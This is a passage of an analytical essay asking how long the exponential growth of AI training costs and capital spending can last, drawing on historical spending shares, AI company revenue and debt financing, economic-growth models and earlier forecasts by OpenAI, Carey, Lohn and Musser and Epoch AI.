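Moore's law appears to have relied more on efficiency than on spending. Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, made this objection to an early draft of Bloom and colleagues' paper in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and he wasn't surprised that doubling a number that large took 25 times as many researchers (the draft's figure). He has a point, since density doubled about 21 times in the period the paper covers, while research effort doubled about four times, or once for every five doublings of density. For frontier training compute, spending has supplied about 1.4 of every two doublings.

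These ratios aren't strictly comparable, because research spending goes toward improving chips, while AI developers buy the chips themselves. But they suggest that "efficiency-driven" and "spending-driven" are matters of degree. The hardware gain in the AI count also required spending, since chip companies funded it with growing research budgets, which their customers paid back through chip prices.

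How long a trend can last depends on how fast spending's share of output rises, not on how much of the growth comes from spending rather than efficiency. If a technology's performance per dollar rose 50-fold a year while spending on it doubled, spending would account for only 15% of the growth in doublings, but its share of output would still rise tenfold in three and a half years. Health spending's share has risen for six decades without exponential efficiency gains to hold it down. Chip research's share, rising at 5.4% a year, could take 44 years to grow another tenfold, slowly enough that a casual observer could easily keep thinking Moore's law required no extra spending.

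### Counting scientists

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, made a similar count for science in 1963. He estimated that science had grown by five orders of magnitude in three centuries, according to the foreword to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the later edition of his book. That hundred-thousandfold rise is 16.6 doublings, and Price thought each had taken 10 to 15 years. He wrote that another two orders of magnitude would mean having "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" and spending twice as much money on them as existed. He concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away, according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*.

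His arithmetic is mostly right. Two orders of magnitude are 6.6 doublings, which take 66 to 100 years at his pace. A 1963 review in The New York Review of Books put R&D at about 2% of US national product, and a hundred times that is twice the national product. But he overstated the number of scientists. The review put them at 2% of the labour force, so a hundredfold increase gives two for every worker, which is fewer than one for every resident. He also held the population fixed while the number of scientists grew. If the population had grown 1.5% a year, scientists would have taken about 70 to 125 years to go from 2% of the workforce to all of it.

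Price expected a shortage of money to become a problem well before a shortage of people. He thought the number of good scientists grows only as the square root of the total number of scientists, while the cost of research grows as the square of that total. Tripling the number of good scientists would therefore take nine times as many scientists and 81 times as much money. Starting from research's actual share of GDP in 1963, that increase would have brought spending to over 200% of GDP.

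US R&D spending rose from 1.33% of GDP in 1953 to 2.79% in 1964, according to historical data from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). Its share of GDP grew about 7% a year, and at that rate it would have reached 100% in 2017. Instead the share peaked in 1964, the year after Price's book came out, fell to 2.07% by 1978, and did not pass its 1964 peak until 2017.

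Price was right that the growth would soon stop. But it stopped at under 3% of GDP, more than five doublings short of the absurd level he had calculated, so anyone who assumed a ceiling of 100% would have predicted the end decades too late.

Two of his contemporaries, Bernal and Mackay, got closer by looking only at how fast spending was growing. In *Towards a Science of Science* (1966), they observed that federal R&D spending had recently been doubling every four years and judged that it clearly couldn't do so for very long, though they didn't calculate a ceiling. Their growth figure was already out of date, since NCSES's data imply that federal R&D spending rose by only about 43% between 1960 and 1964. Its share of GDP had also peaked by the time they gave the lecture in August 1965.

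Federal and business R&D funding make a useful comparison because they pay for the same kind of work in the same country. Federal funding rose from 0.71% of GDP in 1953 to 1.86% in 1964, about 9% a year, and then fell for most of the following decades. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) puts it at 0.63% in 2024. Business funding rose from 0.86% in 1964 to 2.54% in 2024, a rise of 1.8% a year that has lasted sixty years, with some long flat stretches. I wouldn't read too much into one pair, since federal spending rose with the arms race and the space race, and Congress could have decided to keep paying. Still, somebody had to defend the 9% annual rise in every budget, while the 1.8% rise mostly didn't need that defense.

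### Slow rises that end, and fast ones that start from nothing

A low growth rate allows a share to rise for decades but doesn't guarantee that it will. Total US R&D's share of the economy could in principle have kept rising 7% a year for 53 more years after 1964, but it stopped rising at once. Health care's share nearly stopped growing after 2010, when it was still less than a fifth of the economy. A share that grows 160% a year, however, has to slow down within years, or at most a few decades.

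Slow rises also give people longer to adjust. Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, argued that going from free growth to saturation normally takes about three doubling periods, however high the ceiling is. On the standard S-shaped curve, going from a quarter of the ceiling to three-quarters takes slightly over three. For science, the transition took 30 to 45 years. For US health care at its long-run pace, it would take about a century, compared with a little over four years for AI capital spending and about two years for the cost of a frontier training run. New power stations and chip factories take years to build, so companies could easily order the last ones expecting growth to continue.

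I think the better objection is that a fast rise can last for decades if it starts small enough. Science had its 16.6 doublings because it began with a handful of people in the seventeenth century. If an AI budget started at one dollar and its share of output grew 160% a year, it would take 34 years to reach the whole of world output. A share growing 7% a year would take the same time to go from 1% to 10%.

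The cost of frontier training runs could double many times partly because it started so low. AlphaGo Zero's $600,000 was a lot to spend in 2017, and a run now costs about $1 billion, so the cost has doubled 10.7 times in nine years. That is slightly more than the 10.2 doublings that would take it from $1 billion to 1% of world output. The long history of growth is poor evidence that there is much more to come, because costs are no longer so low.

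AI capital spending is no longer a tiny share of economic output. Even if the ceiling were 100% of output, spending would reach it in less than ten years at its present growth rate.

### AI spending on the same scale

The nearest precedent for AI's growth rates is US defence spending during the Second World War, which rose from about 2% of output in 1940 to about 40% in 1944. That is 4.3 doublings in four years. The rise stopped there because little more output could be diverted to defence and the war was ending.

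| Spending as a share of output | Period | Yearly growth of the share | Years per tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| US R&D funded by business | 1964–2024 | 1.8% | 128 |
| US health care | 1960–2024 | 2.0% | 115 |
| Chip research, adjusted for the workforce | 1971–2014 | about 5.4% | 44 |
| All US R&D | 1953–1964 | 7.0% | 34 |
| US R&D funded by the federal government | 1953–1964 | 9.2% | 26 |
| Worldwide AI capital spending | recent | about 62% | 4.8 |
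| US defence | 1940–1944 | about 110% | 3.1 |
| One frontier AI training run | recent | about 160% | 2.4 |

These cases leave a wide gap between slow and fast rises in share. The gap may exist partly because I chose well-documented cases, and smaller industries have surely grown at rates in between while they were new. But the uncertainty in the AI figures is far too small to close it. If AI capital spending grew 40% a year instead of 70%, its share would still rise by about a third every year and increase tenfold in about eight years.

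Growth in AI capital spending would have to slow to about 5% a year after inflation for its share of economic output to rise as slowly as health care's has since 1960. It would have to slow to about 12% to match the faster rise in federal R&D's share during its boom years.

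## Whether AI revenue and economic growth can raise the limit

The counts so far set the ceiling at a fixed share of economic output. But people who expect spending to keep climbing usually think AI will pay for itself, either because AI companies' revenue will keep up with their costs or because AI will make the whole economy grow faster. Revenue is easier to check, since Anthropic's stock-market filing now gives several years of accounts.

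### How fast revenue has grown

The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024. It rose to $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $30 billion at the start of 2026, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and reached $105 billion by August 2026. It therefore grew 50-fold in a little over two and a half years, or about 4.5-fold a year, while the cost of a frontier training run grew more slowly.

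Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently when a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform. Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only the part that the cloud company passes on. If a customer paid $100 and the platform kept $30, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI would report $70. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger than it would under OpenAI's method, but it distorts growth only if the share of sales made through cloud platforms changes.

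A run rate can overstate a company's annual revenue because it multiplies one good month by twelve. But recorded revenue for the third quarter of 2026 supports the August total. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion. OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Together, that is $108 billion at an annual rate.

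Growth has become less steady since then. Anthropic's revenue rose more than 140% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. At 47% a quarter, it would still grow 4.7-fold a year. But OpenAI's revenue then appears to have stopped growing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as in September and nearly 20% below the company's own outlook. People familiar with the matter blamed the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2.

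Sources disagree even about the starting point for those two months. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI's recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. The lower figure fits the accounts better. Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter averages out to $40 billion a year, and that annual rate could plausibly have reached $50 billion by the quarter's end. To reach $70 billion, it would have had to rise 75% in about six weeks.

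Two flat months are too few to show a trend, and the companies' cautious forecasts have been poor predictors of growth. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI budgeted for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and Anthropic for fourfold or less. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was seven times its revenue for all of 2025.

### The cost-to-revenue ratio

If revenue triples every year and the cost of a training run grows 2.7-fold, the cost as a fraction of revenue changes each year by a factor of

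2.7 ÷ 3 = 0.9

so it falls by a tenth. (Companies report revenue in current dollars, in which training costs grow nearly 2.8-fold, and the fall is then about 7%.) A ratio that falls never reaches a ceiling, however low the ceiling is. Revenue therefore sets no date for the end of the trend until its own growth slows.

If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, the top of the range from direct estimates, and revenue triples, the ratio of training costs to revenue rises by about a sixth each year instead. A $1 billion run is only about 1% of the two companies' combined revenue, so at that pace a run's cost would take 30 years to equal their revenue. Revenue that tripled every year would exceed world economic output long before then.

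The ratio of total compute spending to revenue matters more to a company, and Anthropic's has improved greatly. The 2026 figures for OpenAI in the table are rough because they combine the $50 billion the company expects to spend on compute with a revenue estimate based on quarterly reports and run rates.

| Company and period | Revenue | Compute spending | Compute ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.43 billion | 10.6 |
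| Anthropic, January–September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | 1.7 |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $18.8 billion | 0.57 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $16.3 billion | 1.2 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | about $35 billion | $50 billion | about 1.4 |

Anthropic's revenue figures come from its filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026) and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, gives the nine-month compute figures. OpenAI's 2025 revenue figure comes from an audited statement that reached the press, as summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

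Revenue is clearly growing faster than costs at only one of the two companies. OpenAI's compute bill has roughly tripled in a year while its revenue has grown about 2.7-fold, so the ratio of the two has stayed level or got worse. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Excluding some items, however, its loss shrank from $1.50 to $1.09 for every dollar of revenue.

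Anthropic's ratio of compute spending to revenue turned upwards in the third quarter, from 0.48 to 0.58. Compute spending rose 78% in three months while revenue rose 47%, partly because Anthropic rented expensive capacity at short notice.

How soon revenue would become a limit depends on how far its growth slows. A $1 billion run is about 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Suppose the company would pay up to 15%, which is about a quarter of what it now spends on all compute relative to revenue. With run costs growing 2.7-fold a year, the time left would be:

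| Yearly revenue growth | Yearly change in the ratio | Years from 1.5% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | falls by a tenth | never |
| 2× | 1.35× | 7.7 |
| 1.5× | 1.8× | 3.9 |
| none | 2.7× | 2.3 |

The ratio would rise even if revenue doubled every year, which would be astonishing growth for almost any other company of this size.

Across the industry, AI revenue is still far behind spending. You and Bye cite an estimate that all generative AI earns nearly $200 billion a year, against capital spending of about $1 trillion. If revenue tripled each year and capital spending kept growing 70%, revenue would catch up in about 2.8 years, at about $4.5 trillion each, or 3.5% of world output. If revenue only doubled each year, catching up would take almost ten years, and by then the spending would exceed world output. The real gap is smaller, because some of the spending also improves advertising and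 search, whose revenue isn't included in the $200 billion. Still, 70% growth in capital spending makes sense as an investment only if AI revenue grows much faster than that for several more years.

### Revenue has a ceiling too

AI revenue comes out of customers' incomes, so it can't outgrow the economy forever either. You and Bye estimate that AI revenue would reach the size of the world economy in about six years if it tripled every year, which they say is "not really a reasonable forecast". Their estimate is consistent with the 10.2 doublings needed to go from $105 billion to $120 trillion, which would take 6.4 years at 1.58 doublings a year. On the same trend, the yearly increase in AI revenue would soon be a large part of the world's economic growth.

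A more realistic limit doesn't change the time much. AI revenue would take 5.8 years to reach a limit equal to what the world's workers now earn, about $60 trillion, and 4.3 years to reach a limit of 10% of world output.

You and Bye infer from the calculation that either growth in AI revenue will slow within six years or AI will have reshaped the economy. They see reasons to expect either. Revenue surged after ChatGPT came out, then its growth slowed to threefold in 2024. The 2026 surge may likewise have come from coding agents becoming good enough to be worth paying for, in which case growth would slow until models passed another such threshold, if there is one. But each new ability might also bring a new wave of customers, and nobody knows how many more waves there will be.

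A limit on AI revenue also implies a limit on training costs. Suppose AI revenue tops out at 10% of world output and a developer can spend at most a tenth of the whole industry's revenue on one run. The most a run could cost is then 1% of output, and costs starting at $1 billion per run would reach that ceiling in the same 7.4 years as before. Fast revenue growth before then doesn't delay that date, but developers would need it to afford a run of that size.

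### Borrowing against later revenue

A company can spend before it earns the revenue. In November 2025, when its revenue run rate was under $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies then raised to build the infrastructure, much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026.

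The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the chips. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of TPU systems, has promised to cover part of any remaining loss.

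The debt has three layers, which carry different risks:

| Layer | Amount | Interest | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Repaid before B, with Broadcom's support |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid before B, with Broadcom's support |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid last, no support |

Lenders thus wanted 2.75 percentage points more to rely on Anthropic and its chips without Broadcom's backing. Part of that compensates them for being repaid last, so Epoch AI treats the full 2.75 points as the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth to them. Five projects borrowed another $15.2 billion for the buildings against rent from Fluidstack, a data-centre operator that supplies Anthropic. Google backs some of that rent.

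Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The case shows that spending can run years ahead of revenue, but lenders still have to believe that the revenue will come. Repaying all $34.5 billion through lease payments over five years, at an average of 6% interest, would take about $8.2 billion a year. That was nearly all of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 but is about an eighth of it at the latest quarterly rate, so the lenders' bet on growth looks good so far.

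Broadcom and its financial partners, Apollo and Blackstone, describe the deal as the first in a series to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At a similar price per gigawatt, the chips would require nearly $700 billion of debt and lease payments of over $160 billion a year, one and a half times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earned in August. Guarantees also become less reassuring as their number grows. Broadcom can easily cover one lease if one customer fails, but a slump in demand for AI would hit every lease at once and cut Broadcom's own sales.

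OpenAI has signed up for about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, Hindustan Times reports. If the payments fall between 2027 and 2030, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow 1.8-fold a year, from about $35 billion in 2026 to about $370 billion in 2030, for the four-year total to match the bill. That would leave nothing for staff or other expenses. For compute to take only 57% of revenue, as at Anthropic this year, revenue would have to grow about 2.1-fold a year and reach about $700 billion in 2030. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Spending that on compute would lower the required growth from 1.8-fold to about 1.7-fold a year.

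That is slower than OpenAI has grown until now, so its suppliers and investors aren't assuming unprecedented growth for the company. But they are assuming that it keeps doubling or nearly doubling for four years, and it has just gone two months without growing. Anthropic's commitments are much smaller relative to its size. Nearly half of its roughly $900 billion falls due by 2030, according to ChannelNews' *Anthropic : 33 milliards de dollars de revenus et 104 milliards de pertes* (2026). That is less than seven times its yearly revenue at the third quarter's rate, while OpenAI's $750 billion is about 19 times OpenAI's yearly revenue.

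Outside financing makes spending more sensitive to a slowdown. Suppose investors will let a company spend this year what they expect it to earn next year. If they expect revenue to triple, the company can spend three times its present revenue, a gain of 1.6 doublings. A year later, revenue has grown by only 50%, and investors expect it to grow by another 50%. The company can now spend 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times its original revenue, so its spending has to fall by a quarter even though its revenue grew.

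Real investors look further ahead than a year, which makes the effect larger, though long contracts and cash reserves delay it. Their expectations can change quickly. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October. In November the company sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and on the first day of trading it was worth about $2 trillion again. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, nearly all of it for Anthropic. OpenAI had to reduce the size and target valuation of its latest funding round.

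Anthropic could survive a bad year in the markets better than most AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand before the share sale. The financial limit on the industry may therefore first constrain companies that lose more money, while the strongest company continues to expand.

### How much output growth it would take

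The more serious challenge to a fixed ceiling is that AI could make economic output grow much faster. If machines can do most work, growth no longer depends on adding workers, and companies can use the output of existing machines to build more. Compute spending could then grow very quickly without taking a larger share of output.

AI spending can stay at a constant share of world output only if output grows as fast as spending. Spending on frontier training runs grows 2.7-fold a year, so world output would have to rise from $120 trillion to $324 trillion in the first year and double every eight and a half months after that. Worldwide AI capital spending grows more slowly, but keeping its share constant would still require the economy to grow 70% a year.

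Smaller accelerations in economic growth delay the ceiling somewhat. The table repeats the earlier counts of doublings at different growth rates, with the cost of a training run rising from $1 billion to 1% of world output and capital spending rising from $1 trillion to 10%.

| Yearly output growth | Years left for one run | Years left for capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 5.7 |
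| 30% | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| 70% | 15.3 | share no longer rises |
| 170% | share no longer rises | share falls |

Economic growth of 30% a year, ten times the usual rate, would add only 2.3 years to the time before spending on a single training run reaches its ceiling. Capital spending grows more slowly, so the same economic growth would nearly double the time it takes to reach 10% of output, to 9.3 years. These figures assume that the faster growth starts at once. If it started after three years, capital spending would reach 10% of output in 6.7 years.

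Faster growth would also make a higher ceiling easier to sustain, and this may matter more than the delay. AI capital spending would use up all of the economy's growth at between 4% and 5% of output if the economy grows 3% a year, but at 43% if it grows 30%. If 43% became the ceiling, capital spending would take almost fifteen years to reach it. Someone who expects AI to cause explosive growth can therefore reject a 10% ceiling without contradiction, provided the growth arrives early enough.

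### How investment could speed up growth

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of how that growth might come about. It calculates the share of output that goes to AI, rather than assuming it, by finding how much investment would make people best off over time.

In the model, investment buys chips and research, which produce effective compute, the number of operations adjusted for better algorithms. Using more effective compute for training increases the fraction of work tasks that AI can do, and using more to run models adds digital workers for those tasks. This automation raises output, and part of the extra output funds more investment in AI.

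Several things slow the loop. Expanding quickly costs more per unit, because factories and data centres are harder to build in a hurry. Some inputs, such as land, don't grow at all. Tasks that AI can't yet do also hold back the rest, and users of the model can choose how much.

An example simpler than anything in GATE shows why the tasks AI has not automated matter. Suppose a product needs one unit each of two tasks, and 100 workers are split evenly between them. Each worker does one unit, so they make 50 products. AI then takes over the first task at no cost. If the displaced workers move to the second task, output doubles to 100, but if they leave the workforce, it stays at 50. GATE users can choose either of these extremes.

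Output in this example doubles once and then stops growing until AI can do more. If there are many tasks, all needed in fixed proportions, and workers always move to the tasks that remain, output is inversely proportional to the fraction of tasks that people still do. For output to grow 2.7-fold every year, AI would have to take over 63% of the remaining human tasks each year, leaving people with 0.7% of their original tasks after five years. If customers can easily switch to automated products, output can grow this fast with less automation.

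GATE probably overestimates growth in one respect. In its basic version, a single planner with perfect foresight decides all investment, whereas real investors are unsure what more compute will achieve. Epoch AI offers an optional extension that accounts for this uncertainty, and expects it to moderate investment. On the other hand, the model leaves out productivity improvements unrelated to AI, which would add to growth. It also leaves out limits on training data and treats the list of tasks as fixed, although new kinds of work would presumably appear. GATE is most useful for showing which assumptions lead to explosive growth, but we can't use it to confirm that those assumptions are true.

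### How much productivity growth would pay for AI

Bertin Martens, an economist at the Brussels research institute Bruegel, asked how much AI would have to raise productivity to pay for $1 trillion of investment (*The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, 2024). The world now invests about that much in AI each year.

He assumed that digital companies make up 10% of the economy and that AI makes the other 90% more productive by 3%, roughly twice the usual yearly improvement. Output then rises by 2.7%. If digital companies captured the whole gain, they would need a market of

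$1 trillion ÷ 0.027 ≈ $37 trillion

to recover their money. If their customers kept half the gain, as seems more likely, the market would have to be about twice as large. That is close to the combined output of all advanced economies, which he put at $75 trillion. He therefore regarded $1 trillion as a plausible choke point unless productivity grew faster than 3%.

This test seems too strict because it compares the whole investment with one year's gain. If AI makes a company 3% more productive, the company normally stays more productive the next year. Spread over four years, roughly the life of the chips, the same $1 trillion would need a productivity gain of only about 0.75%. The test is also too lenient in one way, because productivity would have grown about 1.5% a year anyway. AI companies can't charge for that growth, so a 3% gain from AI would mean total growth of about 4.5%.

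The required gain also rises with spending. If capital spending grows 70% a year for four years, it will be about eight times as high, and the required annual gain will rise by the same factor before allowing for economic growth. Even under the gentler version of the test, AI alone would then have to provide a gain of about 6% a year. Martens made the same point about exponentially growing costs, arguing that even double-digit productivity growth would at best delay the limit.

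Martens also errs in the other direction. He projected AI investment of $2.5 trillion in 2030 and called this 7% of world GDP. It is actually 1.7% of his own $143 trillion figure for world GDP, and 7% is its share of total investment. His projection for 2035, $250 trillion or 160% of world GDP, uses the right denominator, so the conclusion that the trend couldn't last still follows.

Economists disagreed widely about the likely gain. Martens contrasts Daron Acemoglu's estimate of at most 0.5% with Goldman Sachs's estimate of nearly 10%. Both are totals over a decade, but his summary describes them as yearly rates, which greatly overstates them. Even the higher estimate is only about 1% a year. That could pay for today's spending if the gains last, but it is far too little to keep spending's share of output constant. Both estimates may well be too low, because they predate the AI agents behind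 this year's jump in revenue, and Acemoglu's assumes that AI affects only a small fraction of tasks.

Productivity gains usually arrive late too. Companies first have to reorganise their work and train people, which can lower measured productivity before it rises. Martens cites evidence of this pattern for computer software. He also discusses the economist William Nordhaus, who looked for signs that investment in information technology was about to speed up growth and found the trends so slow that any acceleration was at least a century away. Nordhaus's data ended before generative AI, so they are limited evidence about the effects of machines that can do research. Martens thought the optimistic case would become more likely if AI learned to automate the work of automation.

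Because of that possibility, the objection deserves weight even though growth hasn't yet accelerated. AI investment added to US growth in early 2026 through the building and equipping of data centres, which isn't evidence that AI has made other work more productive. If AI capital spending keeps its present pace and productivity growth hasn't sped up within about three and a half years, other spending will have to start shrinking while investors wait for the gains.

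## Earlier forecasts of when the money would run out

People have been making forecasts like these since 2018. In the first, the growth of AI training compute could last at most ten more years. In another, from January 2022, the cost of a single training run would exceed US GDP in 2026 or 2027. As of late 2026, the largest run costs about $1 billion. Still, the forecasters were right about their main claim, that compute couldn't keep growing at the rate they assumed.

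### OpenAI's trend

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimated the compute used by a selection of well-known AI systems. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, had used 300,000 times as much as AlexNet in 2012. That is 18.2 doublings in about five years, or more than tenfold growth a year. OpenAI first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, but OpenAI's page now gives 3.4. Over eight years, the difference changes projected compute by a factor of about 1.7.

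OpenAI measured compute in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Where a paper described its model in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards for five to six days, which gives 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days by the second method and 0.0054 by the first. OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three. This is accurate enough here because, with a 3.4-month doubling time, a threefold error moves a date by only about five months.

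Most of the growth came from paying for more chips. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results used one to eight chips, and over the next two years the large ones used 10 to 100. New ways of dividing the work among chips then made much bigger runs worthwhile. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years if companies had enough reason to pay. It said "absolute limits remain far away" because the largest runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But going from $5 million to $1 trillion takes only 17.6 doublings, and training costs were rising fast enough to do that in six or seven years.

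### Carey's count

Carey derived that rate of cost growth two months later, when he asked how long anyone could afford the trend. He assumed that the price of compute fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

Carey's starting cost of $10 million was a rough guess about AlphaGo Zero. The head of DeepMind, which developed it, had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, though other projects used it too. Renting enough of Google's chips for the final run would also have cost about $35 million at public prices. Carey assumed that Google's own cost was a tenth of that, and allowed up to $10 million for the whole experiment. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* warns about the same gap between a technology company's internal costs and the prices its customers pay. Epoch AI later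 estimated that AlphaGo Zero's final run cost only $600,000. Starting from that figure would have added about a year and a half to Carey's count.

Carey used two ceilings on spending. The US government might pay 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, which the trend would reach in 5 to 6 years. For companies, he set the ceiling at $20 billion, because Amazon and Google had research and development budgets of $22.6 billion and $16.6 billion. The trend would reach that in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. His overall range was 3.5 to 10 years. The low end is the faster company estimate, and the high end is the slower government estimate extended by a sudden thousandfold fall in the price of compute. Counting from July 2018, the trend had to end between early 2022 and 2028. Carey called these upper bounds and said growth might stop sooner if AI research turned out to be less useful than people expected.

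AlphaGo Zero was already nine months old when Carey wrote, so he arguably started his count too late. *On AI and Compute* (2019) corrected for this and estimated that large companies could afford to keep up with the trend for about two and a half years from March 2019. It also said that companies probably wouldn't want AI to displace their other research, and that the biggest projects might already have fallen behind the trend.

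OpenAI's Greg Brockman was more optimistic. Carey quotes him telling a congressional committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for another five years on existing hardware technology. Carey thought this was a bold prediction, because by his count companies would drop out before then and the government could continue for only about a year longer than they could. Five years of growth at that pace from AlphaGo Zero's level would have produced a training run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2023. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about a thousandth of that.

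### Lohn and Musser's count

Lohn and Musser had GPT-3 to look at as well, and they extended OpenAI's trend to the end of 2021. It implied a run of just over a million petaFLOP/s-days. Google rented out its chips at a price that worked out at about $450 per petaFLOP/s-day, if they ran at full speed the whole time, so the run would have cost over $450 million. They then compared the rising cost with some famous projects:

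| What one run would cost as much as | Cost | Date on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US laser laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | – | June 2026 |

These dates hold only if compute never gets cheaper. The cost of a run would pass US GDP in November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

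Other errors in the inputs would have made just as little difference. Lohn and Musser put Apollo at 2.2% of GDP a year, about four times Carey's figure for NASA's peak, but correcting this would bring the Apollo date forward by only seven months. Their price for compute also proved too high. Grok 4's estimated cost is roughly $90 per petaFLOP/s-day, a fifth of what they assumed, partly because that estimate uses purchase prices rather than rental prices. On their trend, a fivefold price cut would delay the date by eight months.

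They also made a separate argument based on the supply of chips. They estimated that data centres received 35 million accelerators a year and that each lasted three years, which gives 105 million in use at once. A training run that followed the trend and finished in December 2025 would have needed all of them for three years. Their chip count was far too high for 2021, but they also assumed that production wouldn't grow, and the two errors roughly cancelled. Their 105 million chips would have performed 1.7 × 10²² operations per second. By the end of 2025, companies had actually bought the equivalent of 20 million H100s, with a combined peak speed of about 2 × 10²² operations per second. Even at that peak, the run would have taken all of them about two and a half years.

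Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break "within two to three years at the latest," because nobody would spend a year of US GDP on one model. They thought it might already have broken. GPT-3 had used about 3,600 petaFLOP/s-days, when the trend predicted 20,000. Nvidia and its partners had estimated that a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) would need 42,000 petaFLOP/s-days. If that model had come out in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trend.

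### Forecasts that assumed slower growth

Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, which Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla published in 2022, repeats Carey's calculation with a doubling time of six months. That rate came from a dataset of over a hundred models. They considered three scenarios for when growth would fall back towards the pace of hardware improvement:

| Scenario | Years for compute to get ten times cheaper | Extra years from specialised chips | Years left from 2022 | Weight |
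|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 | almost none | 8 | 75% |
| Middle of the road | 7 | 3 | 12 | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 | 6 | 18 | 5% |

Carey's starting spend of $10 million and ceiling of $200 billion reproduce these numbers. At the slower growth rate, spending reaches the ceiling in 8.3, 9.4 or 12.2 years, and adding the extra years for specialised chips raises the last two figures to about 12 and 18. Carey's own growth rate gave 5 to 6 years with the same compute prices.

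In the simulations, growth slows gradually, and the "reversion date" is meant to be when the fast trend has lost half its weight. The published formula still gives the trend a weight of 0.61 on that date, so it reaches the halfway point nearly a fifth later, after about 9.4 years in the bearish scenario. This delay is small compared with the ten years between the bearish and bullish scenarios.

In 2023 Lennart Heim, one of the three, warned that the hardware cost of training one frontier model could theoretically pass US GDP around the mid-2030s, according to Meyer (2024), *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*. Meyer also reports a median projection from Epoch AI of $140 billion by 2030, with costs tripling every year. Another five years of tripling would bring the cost to $34 trillion by 2035, slightly more than current US GDP, so the two forecasts agree. Jaime Sevilla,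 Epoch AI's director, called the $140 billion figure "a naive extrapolation" rather than a considered forecast.

*The tension between AI and productivity*, in World Commerce Review, extrapolates from the cost of the largest models of late 2023 at 2.4- to 2.6-fold growth a year. It projects a cost of $60 billion for one model in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035, which the article finds implausible. According to Bruegel (2024), training costs rose from $1,000 in 2017 to nearly $200 million in 2024. That is 5.7-fold growth a year, but $1,000 was far below the cost of frontier models in 2017. Starting instead from the $600,000 cost of AlphaGo Zero, trained that year, gives 2.3-fold annual growth.

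### How the forecasts turned out

The gap between Lohn and Musser's trend and what happened is easiest to see in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. A million petaFLOP/s-days is about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 42 months from the end of 2021 allow 12.4 doublings, or growth of about 5,200-fold, so

9 × 10²⁵ × 5,200 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP

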